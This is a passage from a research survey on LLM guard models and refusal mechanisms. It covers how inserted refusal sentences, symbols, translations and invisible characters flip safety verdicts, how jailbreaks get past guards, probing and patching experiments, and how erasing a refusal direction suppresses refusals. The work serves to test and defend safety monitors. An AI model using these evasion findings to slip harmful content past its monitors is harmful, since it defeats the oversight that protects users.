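Aegis2, another training set, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses. Besides refusing, these responses offer other help, explain the possible harm or steer the conversation elsewhere, so a refusal is only one of many signs of a safe response. The two Nemotron guards in the table were trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it, and inserting a refusal flipped barely more of their verdicts than inserting a neutral sentence did.

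This comparison supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their base models, sizes and training methods, and the team did not train one model on both kinds of data. The audit also cannot explain the flips in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, because their developers have not disclosed how the training labels are distributed.

In the wording experiments on WildGuard, the fragment "fulfill your request" flipped no verdicts, "I cannot" flipped the verdict on 4.6 per cent of the harmful responses, and the complete sentence flipped 21.4 per cent. Adding an apology in front raised this to 37.7 per cent. The guard seems to respond to how fully a sentence expresses a refusal rather than to single keywords.

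Many harm verdicts flipped without any change in the guard's refusal label, which suggests that the guards were not simply mistaking the whole response for a refusal. The researchers could check this because five of the nine guards label refusals separately. When a refusal sentence flipped WildGuard's harm verdict, the refusal label also changed in 62 per cent of cases, compared with only 19 per cent for Qwen3Guard 8B. The researchers later suppressed most of the flips while largely preserving the guards' ability to recognise real refusals.

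Unlike an arbitrary string, an inserted refusal has a meaning that the guard has learned to associate with a label. Paraphrases of the refusal also work, and an audit of the training data can reveal the weakness before anyone tests the guard. If a meaningless string flips a verdict, the cause may instead be how the tokenizer splits the text, a shift in attention or the length of the input. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Overflip* that five of nine small prompt classifiers let some harmful prompts through when the input became very long.

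*EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025), a report from the security company HiddenLayer, found that short added strings could flip guard models' verdicts from safe to unsafe and from unsafe to safe. It attributes this to unbalanced training data. If that explanation is right, even a string that means nothing to a reader can be a shortcut feature, which the guard model learned to associate with a verdict during training.

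### When added characters break up words

Added characters can also break up the words around them. Inserting a hyphen after the second letter of "tokenizer" may split it into the tokens "to", "-", "ken" and "izer". A person still recognises the word, but the model has to process pieces that rarely occur together. If the broken word was the main sign of harm, the "unsafe" score may fall. Researchers call this weakness segmentation bias.

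*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares three guards on jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) with extra symbols inserted. It reports the pass guardrail rate, which is the share of these prompts that the guard lets through, and the attack success rate, which is the share that also draws a harmful answer from the protected model. Neither rate measures how often the symbols flipped the verdict on an individual prompt, and the difference between the pass guardrail rates with and without the symbols gives only the net change.

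| Pass guardrail rate, plain prompts → prompts with symbols (%) | Llama Guard | SelfDefend | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 jailbreaks collected online | 56.20 → 62.40 | 26.02 → 27.00 | 1.30 → 9.10 |
| 315 prompts in Bengali | 95.24 → 100.00 | 73.25 → 89.20 | 11.75 → 0.00 |
| 600 prompts from multi-turn attacks | 99.83 → 99.50 | 87.88 → 76.16 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Average of all six prompt sets | 70.05 → 90.48 | 43.69 → 43.06 | 2.51 → 2.18 |

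Llama Guard clearly became worse, although it had already let most of the prompts through. SelfDefend, which asks a language model to point out the harmful parts of a prompt, changed little on average, but with a rise of 16 points on the Bengali prompts and a fall of 12 on the multi-turn ones.

The symbols let more prompts past SelfGrader, the paper's own guard, although the paper concludes that they do not degrade it. The average supports that conclusion only because it gives each prompt set equal weight. On the largest set, the number of prompts that got past SelfGrader rose from 13 to 91. If the edited sets were the same size as the originals, the total across all 2,215 prompts rose from about 52 to 95. SelfGrader still blocked far more prompts than the other two guards.

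SelfGrader may owe some of its resistance to the way it computes a verdict. It asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100, and separately how harmless it is. Instead of reading a single output word, it takes a weighted average over the probabilities of the number tokens. With m for the malicious grade and h for the harmless grade, the default score is

score = ½m + ½(100 − h)

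and the guard blocks any prompt that scores above 50. Suppose a prompt gets m = 70 and h = 20, for a score of 75. An edit that lowers m to 40 but leaves h alone brings the score down to 60, and the guard still blocks the prompt.

The grading examples in SelfGrader's prompt matter even more. Removing them raised the average pass rate for the plain jailbreaks from 2.5 to 70.3 per cent. Removing the question about harmlessness instead made the guard slightly stricter with jailbreaks, but raised its false positive rate on harmless prompts from 1.9 to 29.3 per cent.

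The same team added text optimised to push each guard towards its "allow" label, but this did little to get jailbreaks past them. With the added text, the share of collected jailbreaks let through fell from 56.2 to 47.1 per cent for Llama Guard and rose from 26.0 to 29.2 per cent for SelfDefend, while SelfGrader blocked every prompt. The paper suggests that the long instructions in a guard's template may weaken the influence of the added text.

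### Subtracting the noise with a placebo

The symbol experiment has no placebo, an edit that should make no difference, so we can't tell how many verdicts would have changed anyway. Even with random sampling turned off, a hosted model can give different answers to the same input, because the way the server groups requests slightly alters the model's arithmetic. Zhan and colleagues allowed for this in their experiments on reserved markers by running each configuration three to five times and accepting a difference only if it was significant in a paired statistical test in every run.

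*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. The researchers translated the user's request into five languages and kept everything else identical across 1,220 labelled actions. To measure how often verdicts flip when only the spacing changes, they used a placebo that added a space at the end of the English request and collapsed double spaces. They subtracted the placebo flip rate from the flip rate under translation.

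The placebo flip rate ranged from zero for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to 12.7 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Rewording the English requests in a wordy, polite style also flipped 12.7 per cent of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, so the rewording had no measurable effect beyond noise. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed a similar share of its verdicts, 12.1 per cent, when the request was in Swahili. But its placebo rate was only 1.6 per cent, which leaves 10.5 points for the translation and indicates a real weakness.

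Inserted text had little effect on the strongest guards. Claude Sonnet 5 never exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.1 points in the three languages tested on it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not change a single verdict in any of the five. When the researchers withheld the user's request from Gemini, its verdicts on the original English cases stayed the same. It was evidently judging from the agent's actions and the tool results, so editing the request could not affect it. Gemini's stability therefore doesn't show how it would react to text inserted into the material it does use. A test for flips should also check that the edited part of the input influences the verdict.

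A placebo that only changes spacing shows how much a guard's verdicts vary when the input is almost unchanged. A neutral sentence, the kind of placebo Feng and colleagues used, shows how much adding any sentence changes the verdicts, so it is the better baseline when the edit being tested is a sentence.

Averages can also hide clusters of flips. Translation into Turkish changed 9.3 per cent of TS-Guard's verdicts overall, but for the 26 actions that belonged to one hotel request, it raised the share blocked from 12 to 92 per cent. All 1,220 actions come from 58 requests, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their error margins are probably too narrow. A test that makes many edited copies of a few prompts has the same problem, because the copies are not independent evidence.

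### Harmless inputs as well as harmful ones

The refusal experiment used only harmful responses, so it can't show how the added sentences affect the guard's verdicts on harmless ones. If an edit lowers the "unsafe" score of every input by the same amount, the operator could restore the old verdicts on edited text by lowering the threshold, but the guard would then flag more harmless unedited text. If the edit lowers the score only for harmful inputs, their scores move closer to those of harmless inputs, and no threshold fully restores the guard's accuracy.

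For example, suppose a guard's logit for "unsafe" minus its logit for "safe" is 1 for a harmful response and −3 for a harmless one. An edit that subtracts 2 from both gaps gives −1 and −5. Both responses now pass at a threshold of zero, but a threshold of −2 separates them again. If the edit instead lowers only the harmful response's gap, to −3, the two gaps are equal and no threshold can separate them.

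The agent guards show why a flip rate needs this breakdown. After translation into German, the share of safe actions that ShieldAgent blocked fell by 7.6 percentage points, while the share of unsafe actions it caught hardly changed, so many of its flips corrected false alarms. In Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe actions, while its false alarm rate fell by only 1.4 points. Nemotron 3.5 30B instead blocked 5.0 points more of the safe actions.

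### Prompts that the guard has not seen

A guard may be more confident on prompts that resemble its training data, so testing whether inserted text flips its verdicts on well-known benchmarks could make it look more robust than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0 per cent, but scored only 33.8 per cent on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell much less, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent.

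The new prompts are not edited versions of the public ones, so the drop is not a flip rate. The new set also has a larger share of harmful prompts. Young labelled 135 of its 145 prompts harmful, whereas the public set contains hundreds of harmless ones, which most guards classify correctly. Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1 to 24.8 per cent, and it caught only 21.8 per cent of the harmful prompts in the whole study, so most of its apparent decline reflects the change in mix. That change can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Qwen3Guard caught 82.0 per cent of all the harmful prompts.

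Some of the new prompts are also not clearly harmful. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which a guard could reasonably classify as safe. Young suggests that some guards may have trained on the public prompts but says this can't be proven from the data. The new prompts may simply be harder, since many present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research.

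Refusals inserted at the start of a response flip WildGuard's correct detections at similar rates across three test sets. The rate was 56 per cent on WildGuardTest, which is closely related to WildGuard's training data, 65 per cent on Aegis2 Test, and 57 per cent on BeaverTails, a separate set with 1,733 harmful responses.

Young also replaced the instructions around each prompt with those designed for other guards. Across seven templates, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent, while Qwen3Guard 8B stayed between 85.8 and 86.8 per cent. This shows that a guard's accuracy can depend heavily on text unrelated to the content, but operators control this text, so the result does not measure what a user could do.

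A guard may also give no verdict. In the same study, Nemotron Safety 8B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6 per cent of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1 per cent. Moderation software that checks only for the word "unsafe" would let these cases through, so researchers should count missing verdicts separately from flips to "safe".

### Deciding what is harmful

An edit counts as a verdict flip only if it doesn't change how harmful the content is, so someone has to judge the content before and after. Researchers often give this job to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, against human labels for 6,642 outputs from attempts to make four chat models produce harmful text.

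On a balanced subset, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Changing the threshold did not help. For one judge on the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.48 and 0.64. This area measures how well a score separates two groups across all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

The human labellers saw only outputs that an earlier automated judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary outputs. The study also can't show how often judges miss harmful text. Its results apply most directly to reported attack successes, many of which were false alarms by the judge. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that humans confirm.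 With a precision of 0.5, a reported rate of 80 per cent becomes 40 per cent.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably correct errors, since judges tend to make the same mistakes. A judge can also share a weakness with the guard being tested. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent. Such a judge might label a harmful response safe after someone adds a refusal to it, and the guard's error would then not be counted.

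The refusal experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the original harmful text and its label. Putting a single refusal sentence before that text would not make the response safe by the standard of the judge study, whose human labellers used a five-point scale on which partial help with significant caveats still counted as harmful.

Pass rates such as those in the SelfGrader comparison measure only how often the guard let known jailbreaks through. The attack success rates in the same paper are less certain because they require a judge to assess the final answer.

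### The missing test of reserved tokens

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a reserved token on a guard model's verdict. The flips measured so far come from meaningful sentences, added symbols, short strings and long inputs. These results don't show whether a real end-of-turn marker would affect a guard's verdict differently from the same characters spelled in ordinary tokens.

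Zhan and colleagues ran their fixed-text comparison on chat models. Repeating it on guard models, with both harmful and harmless inputs, could settle this.

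## Whether a fooled classifier failed to read the content or failed to act on it

When a guard model labels an edited harmful prompt "safe", the edit may have stopped the model from forming any internal representation of the harmful content, or the model may have represented the content and still output "safe". Both failures produce the same label, so measuring how often edits flip the verdict doesn't show which failure occurred.

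The two faults need different repairs. If the guard read the content but failed to act on it, the information needed for the right verdict is already inside the model. An operator could lower the threshold, train the guard to label edited prompts correctly, or fit a probe to the internal vectors and act on its score instead of the guard's label. If the guard failed to read the content, a threshold or a probe has no signal to detect. The operator would have to restore the text before it reaches the guard, for example by Unicode normalisation, or switch to a model that can read the edited form.

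### A probe and a verdict from the same run

*Unread or Unenforced?* is the most direct attempt to separate a failure to read the content from a failure to act on it. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 matched harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and rewrote each one in 19 ways that a program can reverse exactly. Twelve of the rewritings are ciphers or character codes, two change the order of words or letters, and five change the surface of the text, such as by swapping letters for look-alikes or interleaving invisible characters. They put each rewritten request in a short sentence that named the encoding but did not ask the classifier to decode it.

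The team fitted linear probes to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain text, one for each of the 64 recorded combinations of layer and token position. They then applied these probes to the rewritten requests without refitting them. Refitting could have let a probe learn any accidental difference between the two groups, whereas an unchanged probe works only if the vectors for the rewritten requests differ in roughly the same way as those for the plain ones. They took the guard's verdict from the label logits in the same run.

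To classify single prompts, the team counted a prompt as read if its probe score was higher than the scores of 75 per cent of the harmless prompts rewritten in the same way. This cancels any shift that a rewriting causes in all the scores at once. Together with the verdict, it gives four outcomes:

| | Guard blocks the prompt | Guard passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds harmful content | read and blocked | read but not enforced |
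| Probe finds none | blocked without being read | passed, apparently unread |

A rewriting is classed separately as "unmeasured" if the probe fails the study's controls on it. The software then returns no value, so that nobody mistakes a missing measurement for evidence that the guard did not read the content.

### What each control removed

An ordinary permutation test would have made the probe look successful on most of the rewritings. The test shuffles the harmful and harmless labels many times and checks whether the real labels give a higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) than the shuffled ones. The probe passed on 17 of the 19 rewritings for Llama Guard 3 and on 12 for WildGuard. Taken at face value, these results would mean that both guards decode many ciphers but block almost none of them.

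As an independent check, the team asked the models the guards are based on, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, to write out the original text. The Llama model recovered nothing from 12 of the rewritings, and the Mistral model recovered nothing from 14. If the guards inherit these limits, the Llama-based guard could have read at most 7 of the rewritings and the Mistral-based guard at most 5, so at least 10 of the former's 17 passes and 7 of the latter's 12 were false.

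Length was one source of error. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and length alone separates the two groups with an AUC of 0.65. A probe could therefore succeed by using length, even if the guard had not processed the meaning of the text. The team repeated the test but shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, so that the shuffled data kept the same length difference. The number of usable rewritings fell to 6 on Llama Guard 3 and 7 on WildGuard.

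Length matching did not remove every surface cue. On one letter-substitution cipher, the probe marked 77 of the 100 harmful prompts as read but not acted on by Llama Guard 3, and the guard blocked none. This was the largest effect in Zhang and colleagues' first analysis, although the base model never decoded the cipher. They therefore measured the probe's AUC on rewritings the base model can't decode, and kept only rewritings that scored more than two standard deviations above the average of these. Four rewritings passed this control floor on each guard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the floor excludes the undecodable rewritings partly by construction, because it is calculated from their scores.

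The probe could also recognise individual prompts, since it had trained on the plain versions of the requests it later scored. To prevent this, the team fitted it on half of the plain requests and tested it on rewritten versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The control floor could not have revealed this error because it comes from rewritings that make prompts unrecognisable to the guard, which also keeps the probe from recognising them. On Llama Guard 3, one more rewriting fell below the recalculated floor, with an AUC of 0.706 against 0.707.

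| Control applied | Usable rewritings, Llama Guard 3 | Usable rewritings, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 | 12 |
| Length matching | 6 | 7 |
| Control floor | 4 | 4 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 4 |

Unlike these controls, which all concern the probe, the wrapper test concerns the guard's verdict. A guard might block a rewritten prompt merely because it contains a sentence announcing an encoding. To check this, the team put plain requests in the same wrapper sentence and kept a rewriting only if the guard blocked more of the rewritten harmful prompts than of the wrapped plain harmless ones. WildGuard failed this test on a rewriting that adds accent-like marks to letters, blocking 25 of the harmful prompts with marks and 44 of the plain harmless ones. The test therefore removed an apparent rate of 56 unenforced prompts per 100, the highest remaining at that point.

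The wrapper was hardly the cause in that case, since WildGuard blocked 45 of the harmless prompts without it. The exclusion is also rather strict. Among the prompts with added marks, WildGuard blocked 25 harmful ones and only 5 harmless ones, so its verdicts still depended to some extent on harm.

### The result that survived

Three rewritings remain on each guard: invisible characters, look-alike letters and reversed word order. The team treats reversed word order as a control because it leaves the words intact. Only invisible characters produced a clear count of unenforced prompts, meaning those a guard represented but did not block. The count was about 8 in 100 harmful prompts for Llama Guard 3 (2 to 16 across the middle 95 per cent of random splits) and about 7 in 100 for WildGuard (2 to 14). Before the team held out the prompts, the counts were 17 and 23.

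The counts mean little without the guards' verdicts on harmless prompts. With invisible characters, both guards still separated the two groups, but less well than in plain text:

| Prompts blocked per 100 | Llama Guard 3, plain | Llama Guard 3, invisible characters | WildGuard, plain | WildGuard, invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98 | 83 | 99 | 71 |
| Harmless | 23 | 29 | 45 | 23 |
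| Difference | 75 | 54 | 54 | 48 |

Llama Guard 3 blocked fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones, so a lower threshold would only add to false alarms that had already risen. WildGuard blocked fewer of both, much as if someone had raised its threshold. Lowering its threshold for text with inserted tokens might catch many of the harmful prompts it missed, but also bring back the false alarms it makes on plain text.

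Some of this loss may come from the announcing sentence. Wrapping plain text in it reduced the difference from 75 to 67 points on Llama Guard 3 and from 54 to 43 on WildGuard, though both reductions are within the margin of error.

The counts of 8 and 7 also call for caution because the cut-off for "read" is set so that a quarter of the harmless prompts pass it. Llama Guard 3 missed 17 harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 29. If the probe scored these prompts no higher than harmless ones, about 4 of the 17 and 7 of the 29 would still count as read. Llama Guard 3's count of 8 is about twice this baseline, but its range across splits includes the baseline. WildGuard's count of 7 is no higher than the baseline.

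Zhang and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, since a probe that can't recognise individual prompts tends to overlook some content. But the lenient cut-off inflates the counts, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. The evidence is better for the prompts as a group. With invisible characters, the AUC was 0.77 on both guards, against floors of 0.71 and 0.66. Harmful content seems to reach the residual stream in general, but it is less certain that it does so in the particular prompts the guards miss.

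For most of the other rewritings, no one has measured whether the guards read the content. Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts under any cipher or character code, and it is unknown whether either guard read them. When the prompts were rewritten in one set of altered letterforms, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none, but the probe gave no usable reading for either guard.

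A guard might also block strange-looking text without understanding it. The team found at most 1 such prompt per 100 on the surviving rewritings, but with a more lenient cut-off and a probe trained on the same prompts. With the stricter cut-off and held-out prompts, the count rose to between 7 and 26 per 100. The difference in block rates between harmful and harmless prompts is more convincing evidence of understanding. A guard that reacted only to invisible characters would block both equally often, and the team calculated that a simple rule based on length could produce a difference of at most 22 points, compared with actual differences of 54 and 48.

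### How far a probe can be trusted

A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies harm, such as a prompt's phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on chat models, then replaced the harmful parts of malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B that had been over 98 per cent accurate on the original JailbreakBench prompts still labelled 91 per cent of the cleaned ones malicious, because it had largely learned how malicious prompts are phrased. On two other benchmarks, rephrasing the cleaned prompts brought accuracy for the same model back to at least 96 per cent.

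That probe had learned to separate malicious prompts from everyday instructions, two groups that differ in almost every respect. The matched topics in Zhang and colleagues' data reduce this danger, but harmful and harmless requests on the same topic can still differ in wording. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Prompt format can also produce false signals. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test were mostly tracking the structure of benchmark prompts.

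A negative probe reading is no more reliable than a positive one, because a small edit can mislead the probe without misleading the model. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added a few ordinary typing errors to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a probe's detection rate fell from 97.4 to 85.4 per cent, although a language model that judged the edited prompts found the same intent in nearly all of them. The errors mainly disturbed the vectors at and just after the edited tokens. When the researchers added a short fixed text and read the vectors a few tokens later, the detection rate fell by only 0.6 points. A negative reading can therefore mean simply that the probe was applied at the wrong position.

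Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the information probes find in it by removing the directions that encode a property and measuring how well the model still predicted words. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, yet removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Removing detailed parts of speech, such as noun or verb forms, cut it from 94 to 12 per cent. Any large deletion does some damage, so the team also removed equal numbers of random directions. For parts of speech, this left accuracy at 56 per cent, which suggests that much of the harm came from losing that particular information.

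A model may also use information that is hard to decode with a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count well, but the vectors no longer affected the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split within a single probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They broke the model's vectors into features and deleted small sets of them. Deleting features important to both the probe and the model's answer changed up to 27 per cent of answers. Deleting features important only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and deleting random features changed 1 per cent.

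These experiments concern other models and tasks, but they show that a probe's ability to read information does not by itself show that the classifier could have used it. A guard's later layers may never have learned to connect that information to the verdict. This matters a great deal to an operator who plans to adjust the guard's own decision rule, and less to one who plans to add a probe, which needs only readable information.

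### Readable content in other guards

Guards sometimes represent a difference internally that their output does not show. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) gave three guards pairs of records in which an AI agent uses a tool. The messages and the final action were identical, but in one record the tool's description was missing information, which made the action unsafe. The guards' output scores ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, while a direction in their internal vectors ranked up to 94 per cent of the pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same change to a tool that the agent never used, the internal ranking fell to near chance, so the direction was not simply responding to a shorter description.

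The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last, where the guard produces its label. This is consistent with a guard that read the content but failed to act on it, although the researchers did not test whether the verdict depends on that signal.

They also tried to fix this by training a probe on the internal vectors of a general-purpose Qwen model. Trained on six sets of agent records, the probe reached an average F1 score of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. On sets absent from its training, the probe scored 62.6, compared with 61.1. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar classifier for harmful content that combines selected internal features from all layers.

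### The intervention that would settle it

Zhang and colleagues name the missing experiment but did not run it: remove the direction that the probe found from the guard's residual stream and see whether the verdict moves. If d is that direction, scaled to length one, and h is the vector at some position, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · d) d

This deletes the part of h that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. The guard then finishes running from the edited vector.

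The test should measure the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits, rather than the label, in both plain and edited text. If deleting the probe's direction lowers the gap in plain text but not in edited text, the edit has left the content in place but stopped it from affecting the verdict. If the deletion lowers the gap equally in both, the guard still uses the content, and some other effect of the edit outweighs it. If it changes neither, the guard doesn't rely on that direction, and the probe reading can't show why the guard failed.

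*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared indirect and blunt wordings of the same harmful requests. Qwen3Guard flagged only 26 per cent of the indirect requests that a chat model would answer. Adding the average difference between indirect and blunt wordings to Qwen3Guard's internal representations raised this to 100 per cent, with the text unchanged. Adding a random vector of the same size left the rate at 26 per cent.

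The same push still raised the rate to 85 per cent after Karne removed its component along the guard's harm direction. A push computed from harmless requests alone raised it to 96 per cent. So the guard's verdict depends heavily on something other than the direction that best separates harmful from harmless text. Karne notes that the guard may also encode harm along other directions, which this test would not remove.

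In the same experiment, the guard's internal harm reading fell as the wording became softer. So a guard can represent harm weakly, a case between failing to read the content and failing to act on it. When Karne later trained the guard on requests in all three wordings, the internal reading changed along with the verdict. Training on labels can therefore improve what a guard represents, at least for requests in ordinary English, so the type of failure doesn't fully settle which repair to use.

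A study of systems that classify an image and a request together offers a fuller template for the experiment. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other. Three models wrongly classified 78 of the unsafe images as safe. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard. This is behavioural evidence, independent of any probe, that the model had detected the hazard.

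To find where the verdict forms, the researchers copied internal vectors from the safe run into the unsafe run and measured how much of the safe verdict returned. This is activation patching. For a guard and an edited prompt, the same measure could use the logit gap z:

recovery = (z_patched − z_edited) / (z_plain − z_edited)

Suppose the gap is 5 for the plain prompt and −1 for the edited one, and copying a vector from the plain run into the edited run raises the gap to 3. The copy restores 4 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of about 0.67, so that vector accounts for most of the edit's effect on the verdict.

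Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then erased most of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts by deleting a single direction around the layer where the verdict reaches the last token. Deleting the direction that the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No" did not have this effect, so the first direction did more than favour one answer word. When a model perceived a hazard but did not flag it, the information had not passed from the image to the text after it. Strengthening that step recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of four other methods recovered 18.

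A test on guards would need the same controls with random and output directions. It would also need harmless prompts with the same edit, to check that an intervention doesn't just push every verdict towards "unsafe". Invisible characters add tokens, so most positions in the edited prompt have no exact counterpart in the plain one. Patching could begin with the template tokens after the user's text, which are identical in both prompts.

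## The refusal boundary inside aligned models

Researchers have used interventions of this kind on chat models to learn why the models refuse some requests and answer others. They describe a refusal boundary, a surface in the model's internal space that separates the inputs it refuses from those it answers. If inserted tokens push a harmful request towards that surface, the model might stop refusing it. To judge this explanation, it helps to know how researchers locate the boundary and what it takes to cross it.

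### The refusal direction

The simplest model of the boundary is a flat surface. Let h be the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, w a direction of length one, and b a constant. Each input then has a score

s = w·h + b

and the model refuses when s is positive. The boundary lies where s = 0, and the size of s is the input's distance from it, called the margin.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction by taking a difference in means. This method averages h over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracts:

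r = (mean of h for harmful requests) − (mean of h for harmless requests)

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so w = (0.8, 0.6). Placing the boundary halfway between the two averages gives b = −2.7. The average harmful request scores 2.5 and the average harmless one −2.5.

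A model's average activations on two sets of requests will almost always differ, even if the difference plays no part in its output. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction affects refusal by intervening on it in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from the residual stream suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

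Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that lack information or exceed the model's abilities. Pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

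Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Erasing the safety direction, however, left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent on several kinds of request unrelated to safety. A single score is therefore a workable summary of how readily a model refuses harmful requests, but it does not capture refusals produced in other ways.

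### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

A difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied the harmful requests that a model answered and the harmless ones that it refused.

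They recorded the model's vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing template tokens. For harmful requests that the model answered, the vectors lay closer to those of other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those of answered harmless requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The vectors thus seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly the decision to refuse at the second.

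Zhao and colleagues considered another explanation, in which the end of the prompt also encodes harmfulness and the model misjudged the exceptions. To test this, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the correct answer is now an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word that resembles a refusal for a harmless one.

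For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. This is good evidence that the directions have different functions, although adding either one can make a model refuse a harmless request.

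A model can therefore fail to refuse a request that it internally represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern for some jailbreaks, which lowered the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness signal.

### How recognition becomes refusal

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (October 2026), Weng, He and colleagues traced how a model gets from recognising harm to refusing. In each layer, they separated what attention adds to the residual stream from what the feed-forward network (MLP) adds, and used probes to measure how well each addition distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts.

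To measure refusal, the team passed the residual vector through the model's output layer and compared the logits of words typical of refusals with those of words typical of compliance:

RES(h) = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

Here z_r is the logit of a refusal word, z_c is the logit of a compliance word, and each sum runs over its group of words. This refusal evidence score resembles a guard model's logit gap, but it compares two groups of words instead of two labels. The contribution of a layer's attention or feed-forward network to the refusal evidence is the change in the score when that component adds its output.

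The team compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with their chat-trained versions. In all 36 models, probes separated harmful from harmless prompts better when they used attention outputs than when they used feed-forward outputs, especially in the early layers. Chat training did not systematically improve this separation, so the base models could already recognise much of the harm.

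In all 18 pairs, chat training increased the amount of refusal evidence that the feed-forward networks added for harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. The median share of this evidence that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23 to 64 per cent. In six models that reason before answering, harmfulness remained readable during the reasoning, but the feed-forward networks added little refusal evidence until just before the first word of the answer. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the refusal signal appears at the end of the prompt, after the user's text.

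An intervention by Weng and colleagues supports the link between the two stages. They copied attention outputs from runs on harmful prompts into runs on matched harmless ones, then repeated this while holding selected later feed-forward outputs at their original values.

| Refusals per 100 harmless prompts | No intervention | Attention outputs copied | Copied, with feed-forward outputs restored |
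|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

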